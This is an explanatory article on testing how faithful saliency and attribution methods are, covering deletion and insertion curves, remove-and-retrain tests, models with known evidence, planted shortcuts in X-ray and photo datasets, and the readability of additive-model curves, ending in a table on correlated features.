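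In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) ran the original test on a similar image model. They built a transformer whose class score is a sum of contributions from image patches, although, unlike in a neural additive model, the weight of each patch can depend on the others. When they randomised the network from the top down, the correlation with the original map dropped below 0.5 at the first layer and then levelled off. Since the map shows the terms that the network adds up, the remaining correlation probably reflects the photograph, the use of absolute values and similarities between the original and randomised networks' calculations.

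Shuffling the labels could be more informative for an additive model. Shuffled labels have no relation to the features, so the true curves are flat, and any bumps in the fitted curves come from chance and the training procedure. A lender could train the credit model many times on shuffled repayment records and plot the resulting curves behind the one fitted to the real records. A bump in that curve that is no larger than those in the shuffled curves could easily be noise.

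## Tests that remove, restore or alter features

The randomisation tests can show that a map depends on what a network learned, but not that the map marks the right parts of the image. To test that, researchers change the parts that a map marks as important and measure how the score changes. If the map is right, changing these parts should affect the score more than changing other parts.

### Deletion and insertion curves

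Petsiuk and colleagues published two such tests along with RISE. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Run the model on the full image and record the probability of the class.
3. Set the next group of pixels to a constant value, run the model again and record the new probability. Repeat until no pixels remain.
4. Plot the probabilities against the fraction of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

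A smaller area is better, because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

Suppose a photograph has three regions of equal size: a dog's head, its body and some grass. The model gives the full photograph a probability of 0.9 for "dog". One map ranks the head first, then the body, then the grass. Removing the regions in that order lowers the probability to 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The three segments of the curve have average heights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05, so the area under it is about 0.28. Another map ranks the grass first, then the head, then the body. Removing the regions in this order lowers the probability to 0.8, 0.3 and 0, and the area is about 0.52.

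Only the order in which a map ranks the pixels affects the area under the curve. A map that gives the head 90% of the credit gets the same area as one that gives it 40%, as long as both rank the pixels in the same order. The curves therefore can't show whether the attributions from Integrated Gradients have the right size.

### Early results

In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues ran both tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For ResNet-50, RISE did best on both tests, followed by LIME, Grad-CAM and occlusion with a sliding window. RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. The order was the same for VGG16. The comparison did not include Integrated Gradients. It also had no random ranking, so it doesn't show how much better than chance any of the methods was.

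A 2016 test compared Grad-CAM's maps with maps from occlusion, which covers one patch at a time. Over 2,510 photographs, the average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. Three earlier methods had lower correlations. One of them, guided backpropagation, still reached 0.168, even though its maps can stay almost the same when a network's weights are random. Much of the agreement may therefore come from the photographs, since objects tend to have edges and to affect the score.

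### How deletion and insertion can disagree

Consider again an image with regions A, B and C, where either A or B is enough for a score of 1 and C is irrelevant. If both tests hide regions in the same way, three possible rankings get these areas:

| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| A, C, B | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| C, A, B | 0.83 | 0.50 |

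The second ranking puts one of the two useful regions first and the other last. It does as badly on deletion as the ranking that starts with the irrelevant region, because the score stays at 1 until both A and B are removed. It does as well on insertion as the best ranking, because A alone restores the score. Deletion therefore measures how well a map finds all the evidence, while insertion measures how well it finds enough evidence to restore the score.

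The areas also depend on the model. If the model needs both A and B, the best possible ranking has a deletion area of 0.17, compared with 0.50 here. A lower area for one model than for another therefore doesn't prove that the explanation is better.

In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) found a similar disagreement when they tested methods for explaining segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. A method that covers one grid cell at a time did best on deletion, while an adaptation of Grad-CAM did best on insertion. The researchers suggest that insertion tends to favour broader maps.

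Additive models avoid this conflict. If removed features take fixed reference values, removing a feature changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever else has been removed. For the loan applicant in the earlier table, the contributions relative to the reference applicant were +0.5 for the age of accounts, −0.4 for instalment loans and −1.1 for revolving credit. Removing the features in that order takes the log-odds from 0.6 to 0.1, then 0.5, then 1.6. No other order gives a lower value at any step, and the same order gives the best insertion curve. Since Integrated Gradients, RISE and Shapley averaging all give this ranking, these tests can't distinguish between them on an additive model.

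### Images unlike the training data

When pixels are deleted, the predicted probability can fall because the model has lost evidence or because it was not trained on images with missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way were 63.53% accurate. Most of the useful information was still in the images, but the original network could not use it.

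The choice of fill affects how strongly the model reacts. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion because they found that blurring small regions hardly lowers the score, since a good classifier can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings. For deletion, they wrote, "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". They used a blurred background for insertion because an oval area of pixels restored on a plain background might look like a balloon. Both choices are reasonable, but fooling a classifier is different from removing the evidence it uses. Using two fills also makes it harder to tell why the two tests give conflicting results.

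### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues tried to solve this problem with a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Make a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

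The new network was trained on images with missing pixels, so a drop in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried information that the remaining ones lack. Lower accuracy is therefore a better result for the attribution method. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three collections of photographs, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each setting.

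The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages several maps, did worse than a single map, but squaring the maps before averaging them, or taking their variance instead, gave results far better than random. Hooker and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and 25 steps, so their result doesn't cover every version of the method. They did not test Grad-CAM or RISE.

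Two later papers ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that Grad-CAM was among the best methods and that Integrated Gradients did poorly despite satisfying its axioms. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest had been removed.

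### What a retrained network can show

*GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR tests a series of new networks, so it mostly measures how well a method finds the important features of the dataset. A faithful map should instead show the features the original network used, which may be different.

An experiment by Hooker and colleagues illustrates the difference. They made artificial data with 16 features, all containing noise from a common source. Only 4 carried information about the label, and they removed the other 12 first. The original linear model got worse quickly, but retrained models lost no accuracy until the informative features were removed too. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other 4, and the original model very likely did. The retrained models could cancel the noise using the 4 informative features alone. Hooker and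 colleagues took the result as evidence that testing without retraining is misleading, but if the original model relied on the 12 features, its quick decline correctly reflected that.

ROAR can even give a faithful map the worst possible result. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* using images of two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, where the label equals the first pixel. Suppose a badly trained model relies on the second pixel. A faithful map marks that pixel, but removing it leaves the label visible in the first pixel, so a retrained model can be 100% accurate. A map that always marks the first pixel brings the accuracy down to chance, even though it is the same for every model and so gives no information about any of them.

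*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a map outlines a bird precisely, removing the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the new network may recognise the bird from that. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) found that this leaked information strongly affects the results of pixel-removal tests.

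The shape of the removed area matters in another way. Song and colleagues removed half of each photograph in a collection covering 200 bird species. Retrained networks were 71.0% accurate when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28.2% accurate when they formed one random rectangle. A network can estimate an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the contents of a large hole. Under ROAR, the rectangles would therefore score as a far better explanation than the scattered pixels, even though neither was chosen using any information about a model.

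This gives Grad-CAM's smooth maps an advantage over the scattered dots of Integrated Gradients, so the CIFAR-10 results may partly reflect the texture of the maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* reports that its own method matched Grad-CAM once its maps were smoothed. Song and colleagues found that blurring a range of maps improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it can average out noise and make the existing information easier to use, so the comparison between scattered pixels and rectangles is the clearer evidence of bias.

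### A test without retraining

Rong and colleagues propose a test called ROAD ("remove and debias"). It replaces each removed pixel with an estimate from the surrounding pixels and adds some noise, which makes the removal harder to detect. The original network then classifies the altered images. Skipping the retraining saves up to 99% of the computation, and different versions of the test also agree with each other more often.

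ROAD also avoids the objection that the test uses the wrong network, but it still gives smooth maps an advantage. In experiments by Song and colleagues, blurring the maps improved the ROAD result in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more than for ROAR.

### RISE as a control in industrial inspection

RISE has its own advantage in the deletion test, which hides parts of the image and records the model's score, much as RISE does. If the model reacts oddly to blank patches in one corner, that reaction can affect both the map and the test. This overlap can't explain all of RISE's success in 2018, because RISE also led on the insertion test, which blurred the hidden parts instead of blanking them.

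In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) used RISE as a control. They trained four kinds of network to recognise defect patterns on wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. They used Grad-CAM for three of the networks and Attention Rollout for the fourth, a vision transformer. Attention Rollout combines attention weights across layers to estimate how much each image patch contributes.

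The deletion areas were between 0.43 and 0.54 for Grad-CAM and 0.22 for Attention Rollout, but between 0.091 and 0.130 for all four networks with RISE. Jia and colleagues conclude that the differences between the networks came mainly from the explanation methods, because they almost disappeared when the same method was used for every network. This is a sensible control. Grad-CAM's poor results are also consistent with its heatmaps, which for one network had nearly the same bright patch in the upper left corner for every wafer.

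The size of RISE's lead is harder to interpret because its masks and the deletion test both set pixels to zero. When Jia and colleagues repeated the test by blurring pixels instead, the area under the curve for Attention Rollout rose from 0.221 to 0.693, while the best Grad-CAM result was 0.559. Attention Rollout had clearly beaten Grad-CAM in the first test, but it now did worse on two of the three networks. They ran the blur test only on these two methods, so it is unclear whether RISE would have kept its lead. They argue that zero is the natural fill for wafers because it also represents the background, and that a blur can leave part of a defect visible.

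RISE did much worse on a second dataset, photographs of manufactured products that the networks had to classify as good or defective:

| Network | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, RISE | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.846 | 0.905 |
| Swin | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.909 | 0.927 |
| DenseNet | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.937 |

Grad-CAM was better on deletion for all three networks, but RISE was better on insertion for two of them. RISE's deletion areas may be high because a blank patch can itself look like a defect, so covering the real defect doesn't make the product look free of defects. Finer masks did not consistently help. The results come from one training run per network and 200 photographs, but they show that RISE is not always a reliable reference.

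### Four ways to hide part of a breast scan

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared several ways of hiding patches from a single model. Their vision transformer classified breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They filled patches with a very dark value, a very bright value or the lowest value in the scan. In a fourth version, attention masking, they left the image unchanged and made the transformer ignore the patch. These are some of the deletion areas, where lower is better:

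| How the test hides patches | Random ranking | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very dark value | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Very bright value | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Lowest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout is a version of Attention Rollout that also uses gradients. With the very dark fill, ten standard deviations below the average brightness, a random ranking did almost as well as the best method, probably because a few dark patches disrupted the model wherever they were. Anyone who tested only this fill would have concluded that the methods were nearly useless.

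The same two methods ranked highest in all four versions of the test, although Poolpol and colleagues emphasise how much the rankings changed with the fill. Grad-CAM clearly beat the random ranking in three of the four versions, and also on insertion with attention masking, by 0.637 to 0.505. This is fairly good evidence that Grad-CAM found relevant patches in this model, although the test set had only 116 scans and the model was right about only 57% of them.

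HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM throughout. Its guarantee doesn't cover this kind of network, so the result doesn't contradict the proof. Grad-CAM's maps were also more diffuse, at least in the malignant case the paper shows, which may have given them an advantage, as it does in other removal tests.

Poolpol and colleagues also averaged each method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients so that evidence for and against a class did not cancel. With attention masking, this raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, not far below the random ranking's 0.512. Most of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from separating the evidence for one class from that for the others. Plain attention maps do not separate classes, so comparing them with ordinary Grad-CAM partly measures this difference.

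### Altering features inside a language model

Researchers can also test attributions by changing a model's internal features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The study trained a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise positive film reviews from the features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from one layer. It used Integrated Gradients to attribute the probe's output to these features. Then it increased 116 of the features one at a time, an intervention called steering, and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

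The correlation of 0.256 mentioned earlier was for a linear probe, and compared the size of a feature's average attribution with the size of its measured effect. For a probe with a hidden layer, the correlation was 0.278. For the direction of the effect, the correlations were about −0.05 for both probes, which is consistent with chance. The linear probe's raw weights correlated much more strongly with direction, at 0.410.

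Some of the mismatch arises because the attributions explain the probe, while the test measures GPT-2. The way the study averaged the attributions probably matters too. For a linear probe, a feature's average attribution is its weight times the difference between its average activation in the reviews being explained and its average activation in the 100 baseline reviews. Both sets come from the same collection, so the difference is mostly chance, and the sign of the average attribution is nearly arbitrary. For example, if a feature has a weight of 2 and its activation averages 3.0 in the explained reviews and 3.1 in the baseline, its average attribution is −0.2. With another 100 baseline reviews averaging 2.9, it would be +0.2, even though the weight is the same.

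The result is therefore weak evidence about the direction of individual attributions. The study also compared attributions with effects in one review at a time, this time setting each feature to zero instead of increasing it. Counting only active features, the average correlation for direction was 0.144 for the linear probe, which is better than −0.05 but still low.

The study also edited the text itself. When it added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, Integrated Gradients identified the features that had changed with an AUC of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When it removed the only sentiment word from a sentence, the AUC was 0.509. The study suggests that removing a word changes many features, each by too little to detect. Attributions near zero for every feature would therefore be poor evidence that none of them mattered.

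### Which results survive a change of metric

Grad-CAM did better than Integrated Gradients in the ROAR tests on CIFAR-10, but Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, found the opposite on two vision transformers. They ran deletion and insertion tests on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with black, grey and blurred fills, and Integrated Gradients did better in every comparison. For one transformer, the average deletion areas were 0.186 for Integrated Gradients and 0.286 for Grad-CAM (lower is better), and the insertion areas were 0.554 and 0.498 (higher is better).

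Even there, the size of the lead depended on the protocol. The insertion areas were 0.741 and 0.737 when the test used 5,000 photographs that the model classified confidently and a blur adapted to each image. Grad-CAM can also be adapted to a transformer in many ways, so these results may not apply to the version that did well on breast scans.

Schinagl and colleagues also trained a network to draw maps that score well on deletion and insertion. They warn that training it on individual pixels could teach it to exploit weaknesses in the model being explained, so they trained it on larger regions. For a convolutional network, its maps had a better deletion area than Grad-CAM's, 0.174 against 0.275, but a worse insertion area, 0.591 against 0.627.

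RISE beat Grad-CAM on both curves for ImageNet and wafers, but not for product photographs. The most robust findings are narrower, such as Grad-CAM beating a random ranking on the breast MRI model. Sarpong and Commey note that studies using the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes evaluating methods across multiple settings, which should at least make rankings depend less on one choice of fill or model.

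For a radiologist who wants to know whether a model relied on a particular lesion, hiding the lesion in several ways would be more useful than consulting an overall ranking, which is little help. Each change in the model's score can be compared with the change from hiding other patches of the same size and shape. If hiding the lesion has the larger effect each time, neither the shape of the hidden area nor what replaced it is likely to be the reason.

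## Tests on models whose evidence is known in advance

Removal tests can mislead because nobody knows which parts of the image the model used. If a map does badly, the map or the test may be wrong. Some researchers therefore build a model, or a set of training images, for which they know at least part of the correct explanation. One approach is to cut the connection between part of the image and the output, so that a correct map must give that part no credit. Another is to add a signal that reveals the label, such as a watermark, to the training images and check whether the map highlights it.

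### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a version of VGG16 whose score cannot depend on the bottom of the photograph. The network's last convolutional layer produces feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, which feed into a fully connected layer. The researchers set that layer's weights for the bottom nine rows of cells to zero and kept them at zero during training, so the score depends only on the top five rows. Each of those cells responds to an area larger than the patch it covers, so pixels some way below those patches can still affect the score. Only the bottom 54 of the photograph's 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of its area, have no influence.

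The masked network's top five predictions included the right class for 87.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the mask. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the loss in accuracy was small because the objects in these photographs are usually near the centre.

They then made two sets of 100 test images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen strip. For the first set, they joined the top of one photograph to the bottom of another. For the second, an image generator drew one animal stacked on top of another. They measured how much of each map fell in the strip by taking the square root of the sum of squared values there and dividing it by the same quantity for the whole map:

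| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

The correct value is zero, so every method except HiResCAM made an error. A uniform map would get 49%. A value of 22% means that the strip holds only about 5% of the map's sum of squares, not 22% of its total brightness, so Grad-CAM put most of its emphasis on the part of the image the network could use. Eigen-CAM, which extracts the main pattern in the feature maps regardless of class, did slightly worse than a uniform map.

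Grad-CAM makes this error because its averaged weights also apply to cells that the network doesn't use. HiResCAM avoids it because the derivatives in the bottom nine rows are zero. But those zeros leave the bottom 61% of the photograph blank, although only 24% of the photograph can't affect the network's output. A blank area in a HiResCAM map therefore doesn't show that the pixels there had no influence.

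Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a related result for a simpler network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer. Its weights are random, except that the linear layer gives zero weight to the bottom half of the feature maps. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image is not black, even in the half that the linear layer does not use.

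The final ReLU explains much of this. With random weights, the weighted sum of the feature maps is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the average must be positive. The experiment with the trained VGG16 is stronger evidence than the theorem, because the theorem covers only untrained networks and doesn't show that Grad-CAM will highlight the ignored half of any particular image.

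The study did not test Integrated Gradients or RISE, but their results can be roughly predicted from their formulas. Integrated Gradients would give the strip exactly zero, because the derivative with respect to an unseen pixel is zero everywhere on the path. RISE would give most of the strip about the model's average score across all masks, plus sampling noise.

### Grids with disconnected cells

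Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) tested all three methods in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and used each method to map the evidence for the class in one cell. In an older version of this test, the network processes the whole grid, and a good map is supposed to highlight only the cell with that class. But if two cells contain different breeds of dog, the network may use features of both dogs as evidence for either breed, so a map that highlights both cells could be correct.

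Rao and colleagues removed this ambiguity by passing each photograph through the network separately and giving each its own final classifier, so the score for the top left photograph can't depend on the other three. They also put a photograph of the same class in the bottom right cell, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class. They made 2,000 maps per method and measured the share of positive attribution in the correct cell, which would be 25% for a uniform map.

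Integrated Gradients was almost perfect on the disconnected grids because the gradient is zero in the other cells. On the older version, its positive attributions were nearly as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it. Blurring the maps helped a great deal, and with a wide enough blur, Integrated Gradients beat Grad-CAM on VGG19. It also matched Grad-CAM when Rao and colleagues applied both to the last convolutional layer. Some of Grad-CAM's usual advantage may therefore come from explaining only the last step of the network.

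Grad-CAM located the right cell well on the older version but did worse on the disconnected grids, where it highlighted both photographs of the repeated class although only one could affect the score. This happened even in networks that normally end in pooling over the whole image. Grad-CAM's single weight is exact for that kind of pooling, but not here, because each classifier pools over only one photograph.

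RISE did poorly on both versions. Its maps were good for about half the grids and noisy for the rest. But the test may have put RISE at a disadvantage. Rao and colleagues used 1,000 masks, far fewer than the original paper. Measuring shares of positive attribution also penalises RISE because its published formula gives irrelevant regions the model's average score. Suppose the model's score is 1 when the correct cell is visible and 0 otherwise, and each cell is visible half the time. The correct cell gets 1 and the other three get 1/2 each, so the correct cell has only 40% of the total even without sampling noise.

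Rao and colleagues describe the test as necessary but not sufficient, because it doesn't check whether the attributions within the correct cell are right. A method that put random numbers in that cell and left the others blank would get a perfect result.

### Planting a signal in the training data

To test whether a map finds the right evidence, researchers need to know what the model relies on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network on images in which every bird was in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network told the two backgrounds apart with 97% accuracy without animals in them, so it had learned to use the background.

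The study used structural similarity to compare each method's maps with a mask that gave all the credit to the background. Integrated Gradients scored 0.70, the highest of 15 methods, while random noise scored close to zero. With a second mask, weighted by the method's own map for an empty background, Integrated Gradients scored 0.85. The second result is weaker evidence because it partly compares each method with itself. One variant of SmoothGrad scored 0.063 with the first mask and 0.89 with the second. The study did not include Grad-CAM or RISE.

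The main objection to such experiments is that a trained model may not use the planted signal, or may use other features as well. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a model on the bird and dog images and found that it was accurate on the backgrounds alone, on the animals alone and on both together. A faithful map could therefore assign some importance to the animal. They also note that cutting a dog out of the background leaves a dog-shaped hole, so the background can reveal the animal's outline.

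They solved this by making everything except the planted signal useless. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so nothing in the original photographs could predict them. They then altered only the images with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring the edges or shifting the colours in a vertical stripe. A model that ignores the alteration can't expect to be more than 50% accurate. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 were more than 95% accurate, so these must have relied almost entirely on the alteration.

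A correct map for such a network should place nearly all its attribution where the alteration can appear. This applies even to images without the alteration, because its absence is evidence for the negative label. None of the five methods tested did this consistently. SHAP did best, placing on average 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. The methods often showed a watermark's presence better than its absence, so a map may be less reliable when it explains a negative prediction.

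Grad-CAM was among the methods that fell short. The share of its attribution in the right region did not rise clearly as the networks became more accurate during training, and so more dependent on the alteration. The share also did not rise consistently when the alteration was easier to see. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably explains some of the shortfall. Zhou and colleagues did not test RISE or standard Integrated Gradients, but their version of SHAP was expected gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients.

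Some newer benchmarks use simpler images or models to make the correct answer clearer. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses six classes of shape: circles, squares and triangles, each either filled or empty. The busy backgrounds come from the same source for every class, so they can't reveal the class. However, a network might recognise a square from one corner, while the answer key marks the whole shape.

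*XAI-Units* (2025) pairs its artificial tables with handwritten models rather than trained ones, because many different models can fit the same data equally well. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) used data whose labels follow logical rules built from "and" and "or". Every saliency method it tested missed some of the necessary information in at least some cases.

### Evidence from other images

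A map can also highlight a place where the evidence appeared in other training images. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) made images from two blocks, one above the other. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other contained the same meaningless pattern in every image. The digit was equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. Networks trained on these images were 99.99% accurate, and blacking out the meaningless block almost never changed their predictions.

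The plain gradient nevertheless highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues suspected this happened because the digit could appear in either block, so they trained new networks with the digit always at the top. The gradients then highlighted only the digit. They call the earlier highlighting of both blocks feature leakage. Integrated Gradients gave the same results with both sets of networks. Shah and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or RISE.

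They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. Suppose an input has ten features, and one of the first five, chosen at random, carries the signal. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, there is an optimal classifier whose gradient is equally large for all of the first five features and zero for the other five. The gradient rules out the features that never carry the signal but doesn't show which one carries it in a given input.

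Such a gradient is accurate about the model, since adding part of a digit to the meaningless block could well change the score. It misleads only a reader who takes it as showing the evidence in this image. Leakage is a more serious problem for Integrated Gradients, which is supposed to account for the score the image received. But the blackout test checked only whether the predicted class changed. If blacking out the meaningless block changed the score without changing the class, it would be correct to give that block some credit.

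Leakage largely disappeared for both the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients in networks trained on images slightly altered to fool them. How much a map can show therefore depends on the model's training as well as the attribution method.

### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew what to look for. Someone checking a medical model may not know that the training images from one hospital carry a tag. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) compared the two situations in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

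They checked that the resulting models used the shortcut by adding the signal to images that a model had assigned to other classes and counting how often the prediction switched to the signal's associated class. If it switched more than 85% of the time, they treated the model as reliant on the signal. For comparison, they used normal models that switched less than 10% of the time for every signal.

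These are the structural similarities for Integrated Gradients in the experiments with the tag:

| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant model's map and the correct mask, on images with the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Normal model's map and the same mask, on images with the tag | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Reliant and normal models' maps, on images without the tag | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

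The first row is fairly encouraging for a user who already suspects the tag, but the second shows that the user could easily conclude wrongly that a model relies on it. For dogs, the maps matched the mask almost equally well whether or not the model relied on the tag. Some of that similarity may come from the dark areas that any sparse map shares with the mask for a small tag, but a highlighted tag is still poor evidence that the model relied on it.

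The third row covers a user who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user to the problem. By their rule of thumb, values from 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the two models' maps differed. But the difference can't point to a tag that isn't in the image, and a user normally has no sound model for comparison. Two sound models trained separately might also produce different maps.

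None of the attribution methods tested reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it. Grad-CAM and RISE were not among those methods. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some post hoc methods may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations of models with and without a shortcut to measure whether the explanations contain useful information. This is easier than showing that a user with only one model would notice that information.

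*Feature salience* (2026) explores the false alarms further. It adds a translucent watermark to 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs in one dataset, and to half of each in another, where the watermark carries no information about the class. The study concludes that explanations depend more on how conspicuous a feature is than on how informative it is. However, a model may legitimately use an uninformative watermark. If the watermark covers part of a cat's ear, the model may need to detect it to discount its effect on the pixels underneath.

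A user who suspects a particular shortcut hardly needs an attribution method. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the user can compare the model's predictions on pairs of images with and without the suspected feature. Adebayo and colleagues used essentially this test to confirm that their models relied on the tag. Attribution methods would be most valuable for finding shortcuts that nobody suspects, but the evidence for them is weakest there. They may still help if the shortcut is visible, confined to a small area, and present in some of the many images the user looks at.

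### Are planted signals too simple?

A watermark is easy to outline, and in many of these experiments it predicts the label perfectly. Natural shortcuts can be much harder to isolate. Adebayo and colleagues mention a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. The scanner's effects might cover the whole image and be mixed up with real signs of a fracture, so no mask could mark the evidence the model used.

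This limits what a good result can show, because a method that finds a watermark may still miss the effect of a scanner. A bad result is more informative. If a method can't find a signal that is visible, confined to a known area and responsible for nearly all of the model's accuracy, there is little reason to trust it with a subtler one. The exception is a planted signal that is unusual in a way that puts the method at a disadvantage, such as a very small watermark for Grad-CAM.

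Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method on a model whose evidence is known before using it to explain a real one. A hospital could shuffle the diagnoses on its own X-rays, add a faint mark to those now labelled positive, and train the same kind of network on them. It could then apply the method to that network. If the maps don't highlight the mark, the hospital shouldn't conclude that its real model uses no shortcuts just because the method's maps show none.

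## Whether the curves of an additive model can be trusted

The plotted curves of a neural additive model are the model itself, so a hospital can see what the model relies on without planting a mark in its data. People also read the curves as showing how the outcome depends on each feature, such as how the risk of death changes with age. That interpretation needs evidence, because very different curves can fit the same data equally well.

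### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate system, which produced readable rules, learned the rule that a history of asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying.

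Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered their risk. The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else they had learned, so the project chose logistic regression.

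Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of these patients with an additive model that included ten pairwise terms. They built its curves from boosted trees, but a reader interprets them just like those of a neural additive model. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846). The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, as did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the original project had not noticed. Users can set such a term to zero or redraw its curve.

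The curves showed the pattern but not its cause. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the project, the explanation came from the doctors, who thought most of these patients had probably been admitted immediately. Readers could easily fail to question a pattern that contradicts nothing they know.

The same model's curve for heart rate also covers values that are missing from the data. The data recorded a rate of 0 for the 91% of patients whose rate was normal or unmeasured, and contained no rates between 40 and 120. The curve still shows the value the model would use for a patient with a heart rate of 80, but no patient in the data supports that value.

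### Features that carry the same information

Suppose two features are always equal in the training data and the outcome is twice their value. Many pairs of curves fit perfectly, including these:

| Curve for x₁ | Curve for x₂ | Contributions when both are 3 | Prediction when both are 3 | Prediction when x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0 | 6 and 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 2x | 0 and 6 | 6 | 8 |
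| 5x | −3x | 15 and −9 | 6 | 3 |

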